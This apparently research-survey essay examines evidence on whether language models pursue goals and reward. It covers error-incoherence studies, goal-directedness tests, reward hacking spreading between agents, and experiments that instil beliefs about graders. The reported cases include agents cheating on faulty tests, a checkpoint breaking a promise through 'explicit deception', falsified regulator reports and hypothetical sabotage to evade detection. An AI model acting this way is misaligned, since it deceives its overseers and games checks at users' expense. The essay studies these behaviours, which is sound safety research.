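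The third is that training has taught models to do good work whatever is at stake. Developers reward models for answers that people or other graders rate highly, and the grade rarely depends on whether the model likes the consequences. A model trained this way would write equally well for pandas and for parrots, but would try something different when the user asked for more. It might also do worse when the consequence was harmful, since developers train models not to help with harm. This fits all the results of the writing competition, even if the models do have preferences. It fits the giraffe experiment less well, because many models gave a biased estimate even though the user asked for accuracy.

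The third explanation seems the most plausible for the writing tasks, though preferences do seem to have real but limited effects when a model's answer directly settles the outcome. A fairly simple experiment could test this by using the writing competition's outcomes in the giraffe bet, so that a high estimate saves 1,000 people from a nationality the model ranks highly and a low estimate saves 1,000 from one it ranks low. If the estimates didn't change, the fitted preferences would probably have no influence outside the questions used to measure them. If the estimates did change, the preferences would affect behavior in the bet but not in the writing competition, which would have missed them because of how it tied the work to the outcome.

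## How consistent language models are across repeated runs

Language models often produce different results when they repeat a task, which might be evidence about their goals. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while one with no stable goal should fail in many different ways. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that humans are often a "hot mess" of inconsistent behavior despite their intelligence, and questioned the assumption that a very intelligent AI would consistently pursue one goal.

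### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

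error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if a model makes the same error on every run, and 1 if its errors vary between runs but average out to the correct result.

The formula is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where each run scores 1 on every test its code passes and 0 on every test it fails. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for a single test therefore equals the pass rate, p.

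In the following example, two models each face 100 tests:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 40 | 50 |
| Tests it sometimes passes | 40 (half the time) | 50 (80% of the time) |
| Tests it always fails | 20 | 0 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 80% |

The second model gets a much higher incoherence score, although it fails a quarter as often and its results vary slightly less. Its score is high because there is no test that it always fails. We would expect the same pattern from an agent that aims to pass every test and sometimes makes mistakes, so incoherent errors don't show that an agent has no goal.

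*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) makes a similar objection, using the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that the share of error due to variance is meant to be separate from the error rate, and that such a model would be less dangerous because any unintended goals it pursued would differ from one run to the next. That may be true when the model fails, but it doesn't address what goal the model pursues when it succeeds.

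Bias also depends on the target that the experimenters choose. The video game agent that ran past the coin would miss it almost every time on a level where the coin was out of its way, so nearly all its error would be bias. If we scored the same runs by whether the agent reached the end of the level, it would have almost no error.

Consistent errors don't require a goal either. A broken program that always answers "A" has an error-incoherence of 0, as both RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein accept. Some goals also produce scattered errors. A model with the goal of finishing quickly might guess on hard questions. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. But if it sabotaged a random tenth of its runs to avoid detection, and otherwise did perfect work, 90 percent of its error would be variance.

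### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes that could make an AI dangerous, such as a wish to survive. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

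*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model.

Other results suggest that long reasoning isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Latent Coherence* (2026) instead checked whether seven models' probability estimates fit together. For example, the chance that a train is late should equal the average of its chances of being late in snow and in clear weather, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. When models reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, their estimates were neither more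 nor less coherent. Unusually long reasoning may simply be a sign that a model is having trouble.

A model might also start with a goal and lose track of it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this causes most of the incoherence in long attempts, and suggests testing this by repeating the relevant instructions just before the model decides. If that fixed the errors, it would show that the model had the right goal but forgot it. The essay doesn't run this test.

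Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on general knowledge questions in every difficulty group. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but stayed as incoherent or became somewhat more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The formula may explain the result on the hardest questions without reference to goals. If a small model always misses a hard question and a larger one sometimes gets it right, the larger model's error on that question has more variance and less bias.

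Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The researchers infer that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they had learned a different objective. This is a serious problem for the inference, because either could produce the bias measured in this experiment.

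After these criticisms, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post and now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They still regard the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

### Results on newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks were research questions that required browsing the web and simulated requests to an airline's customer service. They scored the consistency of outcomes as

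(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. That is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that always fails is perfectly consistent.

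Other studies found that many errors are systematic. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using search tools. Taking the majority of three answers added at most 2 percentage points to accuracy, though it should help a lot if most errors are random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61 percent of its errors on questions where it took nearly the same steps each time and usually got the answer wrong, compared with 25 percent for the older Llama 3.1 70B. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since about 30 percent of the answers counted as consistently wrong on the hardest questions were correct but worded differently.

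*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, using two different sets of documents for each question and answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a small Mistral model. Toles and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, rather than chance, cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

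The evidence is strong for Gemini but weak for Mistral. A model that got the easy half of the questions right and guessed on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right, would also have a ratio of 3 without any false beliefs. To have a ratio of 10.7 at its overall accuracy, Gemini would have to get the hard questions wrong about three-quarters of the time, which is hard to explain as guessing.

One of Gemini's mistakes was to assume that all wire transfers are international. An assistant with that belief would repeat the same errors even if its only goal were to answer correctly. Consistent errors are therefore poor evidence of a wrong goal unless researchers can rule out false beliefs.

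### Whether models use the abilities they have

A better test of whether a model pursues a goal is to find out what it can do and then check whether it does it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first tested each model on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's real towers average 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its real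 towers are as tall, on average, as its simulated ones.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measuring ability allowed.

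So these models did not maximize tower height as well as they could have. They might have been maximizing a combination of height and speed, since developers may train models to finish promptly. As with resource rationality in people, that claim is testable only if someone decides in advance how much each measurement counts against height. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their actions, so the findings may not apply to current systems.

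### Cheating that spreads between agents

How a model behaves alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

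Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

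The agents might have been pursuing acceptance, which was the closest thing they had to a reward, or they might have been imitating their teammates. Several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna help to separate these explanations:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
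| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The second row is the best evidence that agents were pursuing acceptance, because the agents in that row had no cheat to imitate. The drop from 96 to 68 percent also shows that acceptance mattered. But most agents still copied a cheat that had earned a penalty, which an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to do. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which no code was marked as accepted. In those networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

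Simple imitation doesn't fully explain the cheating either, since every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass the tests. An agent already trying to pass them, perhaps because training rewarded that, can learn the method from a rejected cheat.

Vaid favors another explanation, that agents take acceptance as permission. One result supports this over the explanation that agents pursue acceptance. When an accepted cheat came with a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. It fell less in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 95 to 81 percent. The note didn't make the cheat less likely to be accepted, but it made clear that passing the test was no sign of good work.

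No single explanation fits all these results. Acceptance encourages cheating, but agents also learn from examples that earned nothing, and some hold back even when the cheat would still be accepted. The effect also depended heavily on the information in the agents' context. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. A fixed desire for acceptance can't explain these differences by itself, because the agents were all copies of the same model.

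## Tests of whether language models pursue reward itself

A language model that cheats on a programming task may be pursuing the reward itself, or it may have learned a trick that earned reward in training, as the video game agent learned to run to the right. We can't tell which from the cheating alone. The usual term, "reward hacking", adds to the confusion because people use it for three different things.

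### Three kinds of behavior with one name

Suppose a user asks a model to write a function that sorts lists using a simple loop. A grading program will run the function on three test lists and score it.

- *Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of a task by an unintended route. The model writes a function that recognizes the three test lists and returns the right answer for each, but can't sort anything else.
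- *Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that produces the reward. The model rewrites the grader so that every function gets full marks.
- *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. The model believes that the grader favors compact code, so it writes a compact function instead of the loop the user wanted.

Each of these can happen without the others. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling and crashing into targets instead of finishing the race. It gamed the specification without needing any concept of reward. A reward-seeker, on the other hand, may do honest work as long as it believes the grader rewards honest work.

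A model can also learn to tamper with its score without pursuing a high score. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained in small environments with deliberate loopholes, one of which was a score field that the model could change. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. But training rewarded these exploits, so the models may have learned to change the field as they would learn any other useful step. The exploits transferred to other settings only to a limited extent.

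Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. He blames much of the disagreement about the essay on the term "reward hacking", which an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues had used for both gaming a reward and tampering with it. When language models began hardcoding the answers to tests, many people concluded that the models wanted reward and that Turner had been wrong. Turner himself drafted a partial retraction before remembering that his essay had addressed a different question.

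The line between gaming and tampering isn't always clear. One of Turner's readers mentioned an AI that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another reader argued that a timer is like a camera, something the grader looks at rather than part of the grader. It is similarly unclear whether a file of tests that a model edits is part of the grader. A single act of cheating is therefore poor evidence of motive, even if everyone agrees on what the model did.

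### What models write about graders

Models sometimes write about graders when nothing in the prompt mentions grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains examples from early in the model's training. In one, a user asked for a post without hashtags to be added to a business's scheduling tool, and the model listed what it thought "the grader" would check. In another, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be behind and did not ask the user about the date.

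Anthropic considers these cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. Anthropic found no clear examples of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also behaved better overall than earlier ones.

In a starker case, a model disregarded the user's request. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through a training run, from OpenAI's o3. They asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a block of data that looked out of place and described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

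The same researchers, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, also counted how often this happens. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30 to 32 percent of their attempts at tests designed to provoke such reasoning. They appeared to choose their final action to please a grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts. Another language model labeled the attempts, and its labels were noisy. The figures don't show how often the checkpoints would think about graders in ordinary use.

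A model might think about its grader without writing about it. To check for this, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and picked 50 random points in each. A tool translated the model's internal activity at each point into a short description, and a Claude model judged whether the description was about a grader or a scoring guide. In about 5 percent of episodes, the model seemed to be aware of a grader that neither its writing nor the prompt had mentioned.

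The same method flagged only 0.5 percent of episodes as *exploitative*, meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader. That figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5 percent figure could be too low because 50 points are a small part of an episode. The judgments could also be wrong in either direction.

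Even an exact figure would measure awareness rather than motive. A student who knows that her essay will be graded may still write what she believes. Changing the awareness and observing the effect gives better evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training. Anthropic found that the representation mostly affected habits of style and presentation.

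### Turner's objection

In December 2025 Turner argued that reports of models cheating or writing about reward don't settle what the models want. He thinks that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it could be:

- using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well;
- repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AIs reason about reward;
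- treating reward as a means to something else;
- valuing reward for its own sake.

Turner's 2022 essay was only about the last of these.

Turner also cites a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model, by gradual steps, toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He had predicted that models would have little interest in tampering, and he takes this result as support.

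The experiment is good evidence that this model had no strong wish to raise its reward by any available means, but weaker evidence about newer models, which have had far more reinforcement learning. Even a model that wanted reward might not think of editing its reward function, or might expect developers to notice and undo the change. The experiment also tested only tampering, and Turner accepts that researchers lacked data on models that leave the reward mechanism alone but choose their actions for the sake of the reward.

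### Turner's two predictions

Turner has made two predictions that evidence could refute. He first predicts that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across a wide range of tasks.
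- This behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

His other prediction allows that a model might meet all three conditions because it is acting out a stereotype about AI. To refute this prediction, researchers would also have to reproduce the behavior in a model that had never seen text about AI, show that the behavior persists after they remove the stereotype, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone with a credible analysis.

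These predictions are useful, but they concern an extreme form of reward-seeking. A model could do whatever it believed the grader would reward in every task, even against the user's wishes, without refuting either prediction, as long as it never tampered with or deceived the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader and measured how much the models' behavior changed.

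To instill the belief, the researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained the model being tested to predict this text, much as in its original training. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behavior to copy. Putting the belief in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 responded to one such prompt by raising the possibility that it was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

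Teaching a model only what the grader rewards would have given ambiguous results. A model that learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code might start using them because it infers that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in an early attempt with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model learned that a fictional EU law favored a certain coding style, it adopted the style because it reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law.

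In the final design, the grader and another party want opposite things. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards some feature f and the other party prefers its opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The *grader gap* is

grader gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

R is the share of responses that have the feature. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the other party has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

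### Broken promises

In one experiment, half the copies of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other half learned the reverse.

Each copy then received a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It could keep the promise and admit that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and finish. The researchers ran each condition about 300 times.

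| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences in percentage points can hide changes near 0 or 100 percent, so the researchers mostly use *log-odds*, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p. On this scale, the late gap is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2, and the early gap is about 0.7. The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to the belief on either scale.

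The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't turn an honest model into a dishonest one. It became honest only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, probably because documents that discuss honesty make a model more likely to think about it. The difference between conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

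In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the checkpoint reasoned this way.

They also gave the same copies a task in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

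### Coding style

Other experiments used choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model has little reason of its own to prefer either option, so its choice should show whose preference it is following. Højmark and colleagues tested three such choices with four sources of preferences: the grader, the worldwide community of people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control, since a model has no obvious reason to care about it when writing code.

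With three choices, six pairs of parties and two ways to assign the preferences, they trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints. They then tested every copy on 14 kinds of programming task. For each pair, they estimated the probability that the gap in favor of the first party had increased between the earliest checkpoint and the latest:

| Pair | Probability that the gap increased |
|---|---|
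| Grader against users | 1.00 |
| Grader against leadership | 1.00 |
| Grader against EU law | 1.00 |
| Users against leadership | 0.62 |
| Users against EU law | 0.98 |
| Leadership against EU law | 0.84 |

The changes in the last three pairs were also small, even where an increase was likely. If the model had just become more responsive to anyone's wishes, the gap between users and the EU law, for example, should have grown about as much as the gaps involving the grader.

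The increase varied a lot by task. On short Python exercises, an increase was nearly certain for all three pairs that included the grader. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17 percent.

These probabilities are also less certain than they look. They account for the limited number of responses from each copy but not for chance differences between training runs, and the researchers trained only one copy for each condition. When they trained five copies of a smaller model on overlapping selections of the same documents, its rates varied by up to 6 points. Variation of that size couldn't explain the 78-point gap in the promise experiment, but it could matter for small changes in coding style.

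### Checking the method on models with known aims

To check that the method did not always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap between the grader and users.

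The method did less well on the other three kinds of task, where the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame that version's training rather than the method, because the original model already favored the grader and the extra training moved the gap toward users. That is plausible, but someone who didn't know how the model had been trained would have misjudged which party it was trying to please. The gap is therefore better evidence of how a model has changed than of whose wishes it puts first.

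A further check compared two models, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with versions that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks that could be passed by editing the tests. Both models learned to do this. For one of the coding-style choices, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood's training in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that its training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

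The documents never mentioned editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why the model changed its coding style to suit the grader, so the training seems to have taught something more general.

### Other explanations for the increase

The late o3 checkpoint might simply have thought about the documents more often. All four checkpoints answered almost perfectly when asked what the grader preferred, but a belief can affect the result only if the model thinks of it during the task. On ten of the 14 kinds of task, the share of the longest attempts that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1 percent at the earliest checkpoint to 11 percent at the latest. The preference mentioned was nearly always the grader's.

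Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still increased. But this is a weak test, because at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's responses on those ten kinds of task qualified.

It is also unclear whether thinking more about the grader is an alternative to reward-seeking or a part of it. A reward-seeking model would think about what earns reward. But a model that had only become better at programming might also think more about graders, because programming normally involves automatic tests and not the views of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to programming, but haven't done so.

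The documents may also have changed the models' beliefs about more than the grader. In one of them, an engineer explains that graders treat a compact style as a strong sign of expertise. A model trying only to write good code could adopt that style regardless of the grade. All the checkpoints were trained on the same documents, so differences in wording can't explain the increase by themselves. But a later checkpoint that aimed more strongly at quality might have responded more to the documents. This explanation works less well for the promise experiment, because breaking a promise isn't a mark of expertise.

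A more serious problem is that the increase didn't show up consistently when the researchers put the preferences in the prompt. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, but the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they were in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five further tests using prompts, each checkpoint was ahead on two, and they tied on the last.

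The researchers trust the document version more than the prompt version, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow and the document version showed that it did. That reason shouldn't count for much, because the experiment was supposed to test the expectation. The prompt version can also detect aims, since it correctly identified the party that a model had been explicitly told to please. A better reason to trust it less is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was worse at following instructions in general, either of which could have distorted its response to a stated preference.

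The document method would have a similar problem if models recognized the documents as fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of such recognition and found one model whose reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the information was a red herring. The search could not detect suspicions that did not appear in a model's reasoning.

### How far the results generalize

The o3 checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so they may behave differently from models that the public uses. But safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency, since the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, already had the 33-point gap.

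GPT-5.5, which also had safety training, favored the grader over the two other parties by 19 and 40 points when the preferences were in the user's message. After the researchers added a line hinting that the task might contain a hidden problem, it favored the other parties by 9 and 5 points. Because one line reversed the result, it is poor evidence for or against the model pursuing reward.

The evidence that reward-seeking increases during training comes from one run of one model family. Another developer, Anthropic, found some support for it in Claude Fable 5, whose unwritten reasoning about graders also became more common over training. But a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it against users. Højmark and colleagues have released their documents, so other groups could run the same test on open-weight models.

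### Whether these models want reward

The experiments are much stronger evidence for reward as a goal than written reasoning is. Past reward can give a model a habit of using double quotation marks, but a fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model learns that the grader prefers single ones. Training also hadn't rewarded the late checkpoint for acting on these particular beliefs, which the researchers had invented. At least in these tasks, its behavior depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

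The grader gap can't show why a model sides with the grader, because a model that wants high scores for their own sake could have the same gap as a schemer, which wants them to serve a long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers. To separate them, researchers could add documents from which the model learns that its scores no longer affect its training or its future. A model that wants high scores for their own sake should keep siding with the grader, while a schemer would no longer have a reason to.

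The results don't meet Turner's criteria. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time, above his threshold of 70 percent, but it didn't have to choose between reward and completing the task, because breaking the promise got it both. The request for an odd number comes closer to meeting the criteria, because the checkpoint gave up what the user wanted for what the grader rewarded. But that was a single simple task, and the checkpoint might have interpreted the stray data as a correction to the request.

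The condition about standard reinforcement learning is probably met, since the documents gave the checkpoint new beliefs rather than examples of maximizing reward. The condition about influencing the reward signal isn't met, because the checkpoint deceived its supervisor rather than the grader. In other tests, o3 checkpoints searched for grading files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, but finding out how a grader works doesn't change it.

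The document method could provide the choice Turner asks for. One copy of a model could learn that the grader gives full marks to an empty file and none to working code, while users need working code. Another copy could learn the reverse. If the first copy reliably handed in empty files across many kinds of task, and the second didn't, the model would be sacrificing the task for reward. Turner's first prediction would still stand unless the model also tried to influence the grader.
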